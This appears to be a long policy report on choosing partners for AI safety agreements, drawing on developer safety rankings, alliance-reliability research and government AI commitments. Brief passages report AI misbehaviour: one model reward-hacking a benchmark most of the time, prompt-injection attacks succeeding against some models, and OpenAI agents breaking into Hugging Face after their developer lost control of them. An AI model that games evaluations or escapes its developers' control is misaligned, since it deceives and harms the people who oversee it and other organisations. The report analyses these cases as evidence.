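| Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 | 8 | 5 of 28 | 0.64 |
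| Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 | 7 | 2 of 21 | 0.81 |

The order changed less over the full year than over its second half, partly because Z.ai passed Meta in the winter and fell behind it again in the summer. Those two changes cancelled out. The full-year comparison also excludes Alibaba Cloud, which took part in two of the five reversals but was not in the Summer 2025 edition.

These comparisons also suggest how large a lead must be to be reliable. No company has lost a lead of more than 0.46 points from one edition to the next, though xAI lost a lead of 0.61 over Z.ai in the year from Summer 2025. Google DeepMind, in third place, led Meta by 0.69 in Summer 2026, so the top three will probably remain the top three for a while. But a chooser can't count on their order, even though it has held for three editions. Anthropic led OpenAI by only 0.38, and OpenAI led Google DeepMind by 0.27, which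 is close to the 0.23 deficit OpenAI overcame to pass Google DeepMind in 2025.

### Why xAI fell

A company can move in the ranking because it changed or because the reviewers measured it differently. The method changed in several ways in Summer 2026. Two reviewers had left the panel and one had joined. The institute added two indicators to the Current Harms domain, one on serious incidents and how companies respond to them, and one on military use. xAI skipped the survey after answering it in the winter, and Meta answered it after skipping it in the winter.

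The new indicators may have contributed to xAI's fall from fourth to seventh place, but more than three-quarters of the drop in its scores came from domains other than Current Harms. Its six domain scores added up to about 7.0 in the winter and 3.9 in the summer, a drop of 3.1. The reviewers criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children, but xAI already had an F in Current Harms in the winter. An F covers any score below 0.7, so that domain can account for at most 0.7 of the drop.

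xAI's grades fell most clearly in Governance, from D to F, and in Information Sharing, from C to D. Skipping the survey probably contributed to both drops. Nearly half of the questions are about whistleblowing, which belongs to Governance, and answering the survey is itself an indicator of information sharing. Meta improved in the same two domains when it started to answer. So xAI's grades may have fallen partly because it said less, even if it treated its staff and models as before. A refusal to answer is still some evidence about a company, especially one that used to answer. The reviewers also had other complaints. One found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research.

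The new indicators may have affected xAI's rank more than its score. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both rose to a C- in Current Harms, which helped them pass xAI. The next table therefore leaves out that domain. Its results are approximate because the institute publishes only letter grades for each domain, and each letter covers a range of scores (a C- means at least 1.7 but less than 2.0). The results come from multiplying each company's overall score by six, subtracting either the lowest or the highest score that its letter in Current Harms allows, and dividing by five.

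| Developer | Overall score, Summer 2026 | Score without Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.38 to 1.44 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.78 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.36 to 0.42 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.40 |

Without the Current Harms domain, xAI scores about the same as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud and could rank anywhere from fifth to seventh. A cruder method, which averages the remaining letter grades and counts every F as zero, puts it fifth. In the winter, xAI would have been clearly fourth without this domain, with a score of at least 1.26. xAI did decline, in that reviewers graded it lower on most of what they looked at, but its exact rank depends on the method.

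The top of the ranking is much more stable. In the same calculation, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta take the first four places, in that order, whichever domain one removes.

### Rankings that measure something else

Other organisations rank many of the same companies, and their orders differ mostly because they measure different things.

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, scores companies only on their published policies for identifying and reducing risks from AI. In 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and rated none of them better than weak. Meta ranks above Google DeepMind and xAI here, but below them in the Summer 2025 index, and the rank correlation between the two lists for these five companies is 0.6. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google had done some good safety research but had made few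 firm commitments in its policies. The Summer 2025 index gives credit for research in a separate domain, which helps Google's ranking there.

Both ratings put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, which is reassuring, but the ratings aren't independent. SaferAI analyzed the safety frameworks for the Summer 2025 index, and the institute still uses SaferAI's indicators. In SaferAI's ratings, too, the companies that changed places had similar scores. Meta and xAI were four percentage points apart, compared with eleven between OpenAI and Meta.

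The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, ranks developers in a very different order. It scores what companies disclose about their main models, such as the data and computing power used in training and how they monitor a model after release. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), IBM came first in the latest edition with 95 points out of 100. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were in the middle, and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

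IBM is missing from the AI Safety Index, which covers companies at or near the frontier. Its high transparency score means that customers can find out a lot about its models, but it doesn't show that IBM is the best partner for an agreement on the most dangerous ones. Anthropic may rank lower partly because it didn't submit its own report. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that did, including IBM, Google, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers wrote the reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

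Scores on this index are also hard to compare over time. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had added new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. As with xAI's fall in the AI Safety Index, some of the drop is due to changes in how the index was compiled.

A third approach is to test the models instead of relying on documents. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that covers 17 benchmarks of how models behave, mostly as autonomous agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results that would put Google near the bottom on one test and first on another. The first test measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did this 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's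 GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models. The second measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. With fifteen attempts, attackers succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The two Google results come from different models, and Flash is the smaller and cheaper line. Ranking companies hides such differences, which matter to a partner whose agreement covers only one model. Gray Swan says it funds its own public evaluations and controls what it publishes. But its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so it would be good for other testers to repeat the results on which OpenAI does well.

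### When disclosure passes for safety

Most of the evidence behind the index is public, so a company that tests carefully and publishes nothing can get the same grade as one that doesn't test at all. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official reports are true, and it leaves out some important matters, such as how well companies protect their model weights from theft, because companies rarely discuss them.

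Disclosure also affects scores outside the Information Sharing domain, so removing that domain does not remove the effect of disclosure. A company can do well in Safety Frameworks only if it has published a framework, and one indicator in Risk Assessment concerns how openly the company describes its attempts to get the best performance from a model in dangerous tasks.

There is still a good case for rewarding disclosure. Outsiders can't rely on tests they never hear about, and publishing results lets critics check them. Someone looking for a partner may reasonably prefer a developer whose average practices they can observe to one whose excellent practices they have to take on faith. The index is therefore useful for choosing a partner even when it misjudges how safe a company is.

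This defence works best for disclosures that could embarrass the company, because that risk makes them more credible. It is much weaker for general statements of concern. The reviewers found that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI often differed from how the companies did business and lobbied. They also found that companies did not always treat whistleblowers in line with their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable policy but had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising the company.

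When companies disclose little, reviewers also have to decide how to interpret the lack of information, and they don't always agree. In judging how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat people who report problems, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation either. Both observations were correct, but they support different grades.

### Whether the index is fair to Chinese developers

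American companies set out many of their safety practices in voluntary policies. Chinese companies publish fewer of these, partly because the state tells them what to do. Chinese law requires developers to file details of their algorithms with the authorities, label AI-generated content and undergo security assessments before releasing some products. Companies that break the rules can be fined or have their services suspended. An index based mainly on voluntary policies could therefore underrate a Chinese developer whose good practices are required by law.

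The institute raised this problem itself in Summer 2025, when Z.ai and DeepSeek both received an F. For the next edition, it gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain, and both companies' scores rose sharply, DeepSeek's from 0.37 to 1.02. But DeepSeek fell back to 0.47 in Summer 2026 even though reviewers had similar summaries, which weakens the evidence that the earlier grades had been unfair. The panel had changed by then, and two domains may have been harder for a company that still published little, so it is unclear from the scores alone how much the original bias mattered.

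In summer 2026, the institute said that the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. For someone choosing a partner, this distinction matters less than the institute suggests. A developer that tests its models because a regulator would otherwise punish it may be more reliable than one that tests them by choice and could stop. But a foreign partner would then be relying on the Chinese government, which might order the company to break an agreement.

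The better explanation for the low grades is that Chinese rules don't yet cover the risks that the index emphasises. According to the institute, no binding national regulation or standard in China explicitly deals with the risks of frontier AI or prescribes how to assess them. None of the three companies has published a safety framework. Mistral, a French company subject to the European Union's AI law, hasn't either, and it scored lower than all of them. This suggests that the reviewers penalise companies that don't publish, wherever they are based, although it doesn't prove that the reviewers understand Chinese evidence as well as they understand Western evidence.

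### Pledges to pause

Trustworthiness is the most important thing for a ranking of partners to measure, and the index measures it least well. The clearest example is what happened to leading developers' pledges to stop if their models became too dangerous.

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its self-imposed safety rules, to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to consider a pause, depending on its competitors' actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if rivals release risky models without similar safeguards. The reviewers also judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework and that Meta had weakened its own. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".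 In a comment on the Future of Life Institute's web page, Russell accused companies of planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed the same, and only Google DeepMind's fell. The four indicators in this domain cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks, but not whether it has kept its earlier promises. Anthropic's new policy was the most detailed of the five that companies had published, and it provided for outside reviews. It could therefore earn a higher grade as a document even though it dropped the commitment that would have burdened the company most.

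Anthropic's defenders can argue that a pause by one careful developer would do little good if careless ones continued, and might do harm by giving them the lead. A promise to pause regardless of competitors may never have been believable, and a company that openly revises such a promise is more honest than one that leaves it in place while planning to ignore it.

Anthropic gave up its pledge as its models were approaching the capabilities the pledge was meant to cover, which is exactly when a partner would have wanted to rely on it. A conditional promise is also easy to escape, because the company that made it decides whether the condition holds. The institute made a similar criticism of the developers' calls for a joint slowdown. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause.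 But each proposal depended on many companies in several countries stopping at the same time under terms they could all verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and none specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

The retreat is strong evidence against relying on any of these developers to restrain itself alone. It is weaker evidence that they would break a mutual agreement with inspections, because their main excuse was that no such agreement existed. The ranking helps little with either question, since the four companies that retreated hold its top four places.

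### Incidents after the evidence closed

The evidence for the Summer 2026 edition ends on 3 June. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the month the index appeared, and the less severe incidents at Anthropic became known later in the summer. The two highest-ranked developers had both lost control of agents that reached other organisations' systems, and the reviewers could not have taken this into account.

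At their harshest, the reviewers would have given OpenAI zero in Current Harms instead of a C. This would have lowered its overall score from 2.28 to an estimated 1.90–1.95, below Google DeepMind's 2.01. A zero for Anthropic would have lowered its score from 2.66 to an estimated 2.16–2.21. If the reviewers had given zeros to only these two, Google DeepMind would have moved up to second place, and all three would still have been well ahead of Meta.

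The reviewers would probably have been less severe, since the incidents bear directly on only one of nine indicators in that domain. They might also have lowered the grades for Existential Safety, which includes how well companies monitor and control the models they use internally. But a developer that promptly disclosed a break-in could have gained a little in Information Sharing, where one indicator rewards companies for reporting serious incidents.

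That reward is sensible, because without it companies would have more reason to hide what went wrong. But a developer that has disclosed no incidents may have better control of its agents, or may not have looked closely at what they did. Someone who relies on an index built on public evidence can't tell which is true.

Military use is similarly hard to judge. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all dropped earlier bans on it between 2024 and 2026, while xAI and Mistral sought defence work. The reviewers explicitly weighed this only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but gave it credit for refusing to allow domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic still had the highest grade in Current Harms. Someone who would rule out a partner for complicity in a particular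 military campaign, as Margalit's test might, could not identify such complicity from a grade of B-.

### What a chooser can do with the ranking

The index is good enough to draw up a shortlist. The gap between the top three and the rest has lasted through three editions, remains when any one domain is removed, and is larger than any lead a company has lost. An institute that wants a partner with established testing and published rules has good reason to start with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has much less reason to prefer Z.ai to Alibaba Cloud, or either of them to xAI.

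Within the shortlist, the grade in the relevant domain is usually more informative than the overall score. For joint testing, Anthropic's first place overall matters little, because all three companies have a C+ in Risk Assessment and OpenAI is slightly ahead there. For incident notification, each company's record of reporting past incidents would be more useful than any grade. For a common release threshold, the grade for safety frameworks could mislead, since two of the companies that weakened their pledges improved in that domain.

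A grade can't replace an estimate of whether a partner will comply. Anthropic's score of 2.66 out of 4.3 doesn't mean Anthropic would keep an agreement 62% of the time, and nobody has tested whether companies with higher scores keep more of their promises. The top-ranked developer may therefore still fall short of the trust threshold.

A developer with a low rank is also not necessarily the most dangerous. Mistral came last in Summer 2026, but its models may be able to do much less damage than those of the three leaders. Someone who wants to start with the most dangerous developer would need a separate estimate of what each company's models can do, and might well choose a company from the top of the list.

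## Ranking states, and how long a ranking holds

Most government promises about AI are less than four years old, which is too short a record to show who keeps them. Military alliances have a much longer record. For centuries, states have signed treaties promising help, neutrality or non-aggression, and when war came, everyone could see whether they kept their promises. The comparison with AI is imperfect. Fighting for an ally demands more of a state than most AI agreements would, but a state can't hide a failure to fight, whereas it might train a dangerous model in secret.

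### How often allies kept their promises

Early statistics on alliance reliability were discouraging. In a 1980 study of wars between 1816 and 1965, the political scientist Alan Sabrosky found that the allies of states at war had fought on their side in 27% of cases, according to *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a review for Norway's defence research establishment.

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that allies kept their promises 74.5% of the time, based on what each treaty required. They took the wars from 1816 to 1944, identified the alliances of the states involved, and checked whether each war met the treaty's conditions. Many treaties applied only to a particular enemy or region, and many did not require the allies to fight at all. Leeds and colleagues counted a promise as kept if the ally fought or stayed neutral as agreed,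 and as broken if the ally fought against its partner or withheld promised help.

A later case shows how much this matters. When India and Pakistan went to war in 1971, the United States belonged with Pakistan to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, but its obligation covered only communist aggression. By Sabrosky's method, America's absence from the war would count against that alliance. By the method of Leeds and colleagues, the treaty did not apply. (A separate agreement of 1959 did commit the United States to Pakistan's defence.)

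Sabrosky in effect measured how often allies fight together, while Leeds and colleagues measured how often allies keep the commitments they signed. Someone choosing a partner needs to know both, because a government that promises to support testing "where appropriate" can keep that promise and still be of little use.

The figure is lower over a longer period. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, used much the same method up to 2003 and found that states kept only 50% of their commitments, and 41% of their promises to defend an ally. The counts and percentages in Storm's review imply that states kept 36 of 59 defence commitments before 1945 (61%) and 6 of 43 from 1945 on (14%); the United States kept none.

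Storm doubts that the United States is so unreliable. Its record after 1945 consists of five tests. Two come from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras, both of which it had promised to defend. A third is the 1958 crisis, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. The American navy escorted Taiwanese supply ships and the crisis subsided, but this counts as a broken promise because the United States did not enter a war. A state counts as entering a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 in battle. Yet the treaty only required the United States to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes".

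The sample also leaves out the alliances that worked best. If an alliance deters an attack, no war tests it, so it can't be counted as kept. Only 19% of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003 faced such a test, compared with 53% of those active earlier. NATO never appears, because the one time its members invoked their mutual defence clause, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the attacker was not a state.

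The most recent estimate lies between the extremes. In *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) used updated data and several coding rules, and found that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two centuries. They also found lower reliability after the Second World War, especially for alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for the low figure among these larger alliances.

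| Study | Period | What counts as keeping the promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Fighting on the ally's side | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Doing what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required | 50% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | About 200 years | Several rules compared | About 67% |

These differences are large enough to change a decision. In the earlier example of two developers, cooperation required a 43% chance that the partner would comply, or 20% with verification. A state that keeps two-thirds of its promises easily meets the 43% requirement, but one that keeps 14% falls short of even the 20% needed with verification. It is therefore better to ask what a particular state has promised, and what keeping that promise would require of it, than to rely on an average over all treaties.

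The alliance data are more useful for showing when states break their commitments. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that violations were more likely when a state's power or policymaking process had changed since it signed. Major powers and non-democracies also broke more promises, which Leeds attributes to the milder consequences they face for doing so. Both findings are worrying for AI because the United States and China are major powers, and each hopes that AI will make it more powerful.

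### Whether democracies are better partners

Choosing a partner would be simpler if democracies were more reliable than other states. The usual argument that they are comes from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994). In Fearon's model of a crisis, two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down is penalized at home, and these penalties, which Fearon calls audience costs, grow as the public confrontation continues. Democratic leaders face stronger domestic audiences, so they back down less often and other states have more reason to believe them.

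Fearon modelled threats, but the same reasoning applies to promises. It implies that a democracy will keep an AI agreement if the agreement is public, a breach would be obvious, and voters would mind. It gives little reason to expect a government to keep a private understanding between officials, or a vague promise that it can claim to have kept whatever it does.

The weak point, as Patell and Guest's doubts about American voters suggest, is the assumption that voters punish inconsistency. They may care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what their leader said two years ago. Autocrats can also be punished for breaking a promise, if the elites around them are able to act together against a leader and foreigners can see that they have this power.

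Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch made the opposite argument in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). Majorities in a democracy change, and a new majority may never have wanted the old one's commitments. In that case, its leaders lose nothing by dropping them, and may have won office by promising to. Gartzke and Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely to intervene on behalf of their allies. By this argument, an AI agreement with a democracy would be fairly safe until an election brings its opponents to power.

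*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) tests the effect of such changes more directly, using alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. When a leader came to power with the support of different groups in society than the previous leader, non-democracies were more likely to end alliances early, but democracies were not. This is good evidence against Gartzke and Gleditsch's explanation, at least for formal treaties.

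The political scientists Nieman and Gibler suspect that both sides of the dispute have mistaken the effect of geography for the effect of democracy. Democracies tend to be in peaceful regions, where nobody calls on them to honour an alliance, so they have few opportunities to break one. Once Nieman and Gibler account for how threatening a state's surroundings are, democracies are neither more nor less reliable than other states. Democracies may also keep their promises because they limit their alliances to conditions under which they expect to be willing to fight.

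Even if both sides were partly right, the better partner would depend on how long the agreement has to last. Suppose, using invented figures, that a democracy has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement through an ordinary year but only a 50% chance in a year when power changes hands, while an autocracy has an 85% chance every year. If power changes hands in the democracy in the fourth year, the chances that each agreement still stands are as follows.

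| Years since signing | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% |
| 3 | 86% | 61% |
| 4 | 43% | 52% |

The democracy is the better partner for the first three years and the worse one after that. This reversal matters when choosing a partner to help limit development for a decade, but not when choosing one for joint tests next spring.

### Four governments since 2023

The United Kingdom put the Bletchley Declaration to governments at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. The declaration recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The United Kingdom, the United States, China and the European Union all signed it, but their records on AI have since diverged.

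| | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main national rules | Executive order on AI safety (2023), since revoked | Rules on generative AI (2023) and on labelling its output (2025) | AI Act (2024), with duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025 | No law specific to frontier AI |
| Public body for testing or guidance | AI Safety Institute (2023), now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | China AI Safety and Development Association (2025), a network of institutions | AI Office (2024) | AI Safety Institute (2023), now the AI Security Institute |
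| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | Signed | Refused |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | On neither published list, though three members signed | On one of the two lists |

A ranking by promises made in 2023 would have put the United States near the top. President Joe Biden's executive order of that October required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, so a foreign government that had planned around the order could no longer rely on it.

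The next table lists twelve times one of the four reversed, delayed, retreated from or returned to an earlier position. A change of government means that a different party or leader had come to power since the earlier position.

| Date | What happened | Change of government? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | China declined to endorse a blueprint on military AI, after endorsing a similar appeal in 2023 | No |
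| January 2025 | The US revoked its 2023 executive order | Yes, and it was the cause |
| February 2025 | The US refused the Paris summit statement | Yes, and it was probably the cause |
| February 2025 | The UK refused the same statement | Yes, but it was probably not the cause |
| February 2025 | The UK replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name | Yes, but it was probably not the cause |
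| February 2025 | The European Commission gave up a planned law on liability for AI | No |
| 2025 | China left its planned AI law out of the year's legislative programme | No |
| June 2025 | The US dropped "Safety" from its institute's name | Yes, and it was probably the cause |
| 2025 | The UK postponed a bill on the most powerful models | No |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, and lawmakers later agreed | No |
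| September 2026 | The US moved back towards common safety rules with the White House Accord | No |
| November 2026 | China did not sign the Paris Call, after signing the 2025 summit statement | No |

A change of government explains three of the twelve cases, all of them American. The two British cases marked "yes" came after Labour defeated the Conservatives in July 2024, but Labour had campaigned for binding rules on the most powerful models and then postponed the bill itself, which suggests that its priorities changed in office. The other six cases marked "no" outside Britain include three in China, whose leadership had not changed.

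The list gives some support to Gartzke and Gleditsch in the American case, but it also shows that a government can change its position without an election. China's position has shifted even though it doesn't have elections. But twelve cases chosen by hand can't establish a general rule, and they differ greatly in importance. Britain's refusal to sign the 2025 Paris statement was hardly a retreat from safety, since it complained that the statement did not deal adequately with national security. Renaming an institute may also change little about its work. Britain's institute kept testing models after it was renamed, and the agreements with Canada and Norway show that it kept looking for partners.

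How a government makes a commitment probably matters more than whether it is a democracy. One president issued the American order and another revoked it, each acting alone. The EU could delay part of the AI Act only after the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states had agreed, and by then the duties for developers of general-purpose models had taken effect. The form of the commitment may also reconcile the American reversals with the findings of Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, who studied formal alliances. Most AI promises of the past three years are orders, declarations and statements of intent, which a successor can abandon much more easily than a formal alliance.

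A ranking of the four as partners would therefore soon be out of date. The United States would have fallen sharply between late 2024 and early 2025, then partly recovered in September 2026, when it backed the accord and agreed to the dialogue with China. The EU would have kept its place better than the others because its main promise is a law, but anyone relying on the date of a particular rule would still have had to wait at least a year longer for it.

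### What a government can deliver

A state that intends to keep an agreement is useful only if its developers comply. Suppose one government has a 90% chance of standing by an agreement but can only urge its companies to follow it, and they comply half the time. Another has a 60% chance of standing by it, but has a law that secures compliance 90% of the time. The first has a 45% chance of delivering what it promised and the second has a 54% chance, so the second is the better partner even though it is more likely to abandon the agreement.

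The four differ greatly in this respect. China can compel its companies, though not yet under rules specific to frontier AI. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models, including American companies that sell in Europe, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Yet it has few frontier developers of its own, and a foreign one can avoid the law by withholding a model from the European market. Britain hosts Google DeepMind, but the parent company is American, and the institute in London tests models with their developers' agreement.

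The United States has the most important developers but few federal means of holding them to a safety standard, and its accord is voluntary. American laws aimed at frontier developers come from states such as California. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome. A foreign government that wants to bind American developers may gain more by cooperating with California than with the federal government, as long as California's law survives.

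Washington can nevertheless put great pressure on a developer that insists on a limit the government dislikes. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 it rejected Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's demand to remove them.

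On 3 March, Hegseth determined under two laws that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, which allowed the Pentagon to keep contractors from using the company's products in defence work. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) noted that this authority was normally reserved for foreign adversaries and that the decision put a $200 million contract at risk. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against its rival, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

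Anthropic challenged the two determinations in different courts. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one, ruling that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views". On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority read the second law as covering suppliers with no hostile intent.

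The government's strongest argument was that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The government gave the court evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The majority found the concern reasonable and concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, rather than to punish it for its views on AI safety.

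The case is still pending. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear it, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

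A foreign safety institute has reason to worry about the majority's reasoning. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to a model after delivering it. Shared safety standards will often require developers to train models to refuse certain requests. An American government that disliked one of those refusals could try to treat that refusal as a supply-chain risk too.

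This power has limits. The determination did not order Anthropic to change its models, and the surviving ruling concerns defence contracts, not sales to hospitals or banks. Even so, Anthropic estimates that its exclusion has lost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Most developers would hesitate to risk such a loss to keep a promise to a foreign institute.

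The dispute also gives potential partners better evidence about Anthropic than any published policy, because the company kept two limits when dropping them would have been profitable. It may have lost less by refusing than it appears, since some customers and employees probably admired the refusal, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. It also weakened its pledge to pause development in the same month that it refused the Pentagon. Its firmness about military use of its models is therefore weak evidence that it would hold back a model while competitors released theirs.

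### What surveys and indexes leave out

Public opinion gives a different order of states. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China, while 55% trusted their own government.

This can matter to a government that has to defend a partnership to its voters, since in most places an agreement with Brussels would be easier to defend than one with Beijing. But few respondents can have known much about the AI Act or China's rules on generative AI, and their answers probably reflect what they think of each power in general. The survey did not ask about Britain as a regulator of AI abroad. It also took place before the EU delayed its rules for high-risk uses and the American accord was reached,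 so opinions may have changed since.

The Global Index on Responsible AI (2024) compares what governments have done. Researchers in 138 countries collected evidence on 19 topics, one of which is the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI systems. They looked at laws and policies, government action and the work of groups outside government. The Netherlands came first. Most of the other topics are matters such as labour rights, gender equality and cultural diversity, so a country can rank high without having done much about dangerous models.

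The evidence for that edition ends in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley Declaration. It includes the first weeks of Biden's executive order but none of the twelve changes of position listed above. The edition also covers countries with no frontier developers, whose governments could keep every promise about frontier models without restraining anyone.

Neither Pew nor the index measured whether a government had kept an agreement with another state when breaking it would have benefited that government, or whether its developers had complied. Anyone choosing a state to cooperate with could learn more by starting from the specific promise they want and checking who in each candidate state could revoke it, when power might next change hands, and whether a law obliges the developers to comply.

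## Criteria for choosing a partner

A ranking can produce a shortlist, but the chooser must still decide whether each candidate on it is worth including in a given agreement. Seven criteria cover most of what matters in that decision.

| Criterion | Definition | How to observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk | How much less harm everyone can expect if the partner complies | Compare what the agreement requires with what the partner already does |
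| Verification | Whether the chooser could discover cheating without relying on the partner's word | Find out who does the checking, who pays them and what they may publish |
| Ability to deliver | Whether the partner could keep the promise if it wanted to | Look at its staff, budget, legal powers and control over its own systems |
| Exposure | What the partner could do with whatever the chooser shares | List each item and everyone who could get hold of it |
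| Price paid | What the partner has given up to show its intentions | Look for past sacrifices that a cheat would have avoided |
| Durability | Whether the promise would survive a change of leaders | Find out who can revoke it and when power may next change hands |
| Alternatives | How much worse the chooser would do with someone else | Assess the next-best candidate in the same way |

### Cases that strain the criteria

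The fall in risk is easy to overestimate because partners often promise what they already do. BetaKit reported that ten companies joined the Paris Call and agreed, among other things, to permit some independent testing. But two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, already had testing agreements with the American safety institute, dating from August 2024. Their new promise might open their models to testers elsewhere, but it changed little for American officials. Google did not sign in Paris, but by then it had agreed to let the same institute test its models before release, so its absence mattered less for testing than it might appear.

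An agreement can require verification that reveals very little. The signatories of the White House Accord agreed to work with an independent auditor, but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no detailed standards for what the auditor must test, imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, is more optimistic. It welcomes the developers' freedom to choose an auditor without government licensing, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company for breaking a public promise. That would be a real penalty, but someone would first have to discover the breach, and an auditor who depends on the developer for fees and access has some reason not to investigate thoroughly.

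Auditors also need company employees who will talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, an audit of OpenAI would be less informative than one would expect from its contract.

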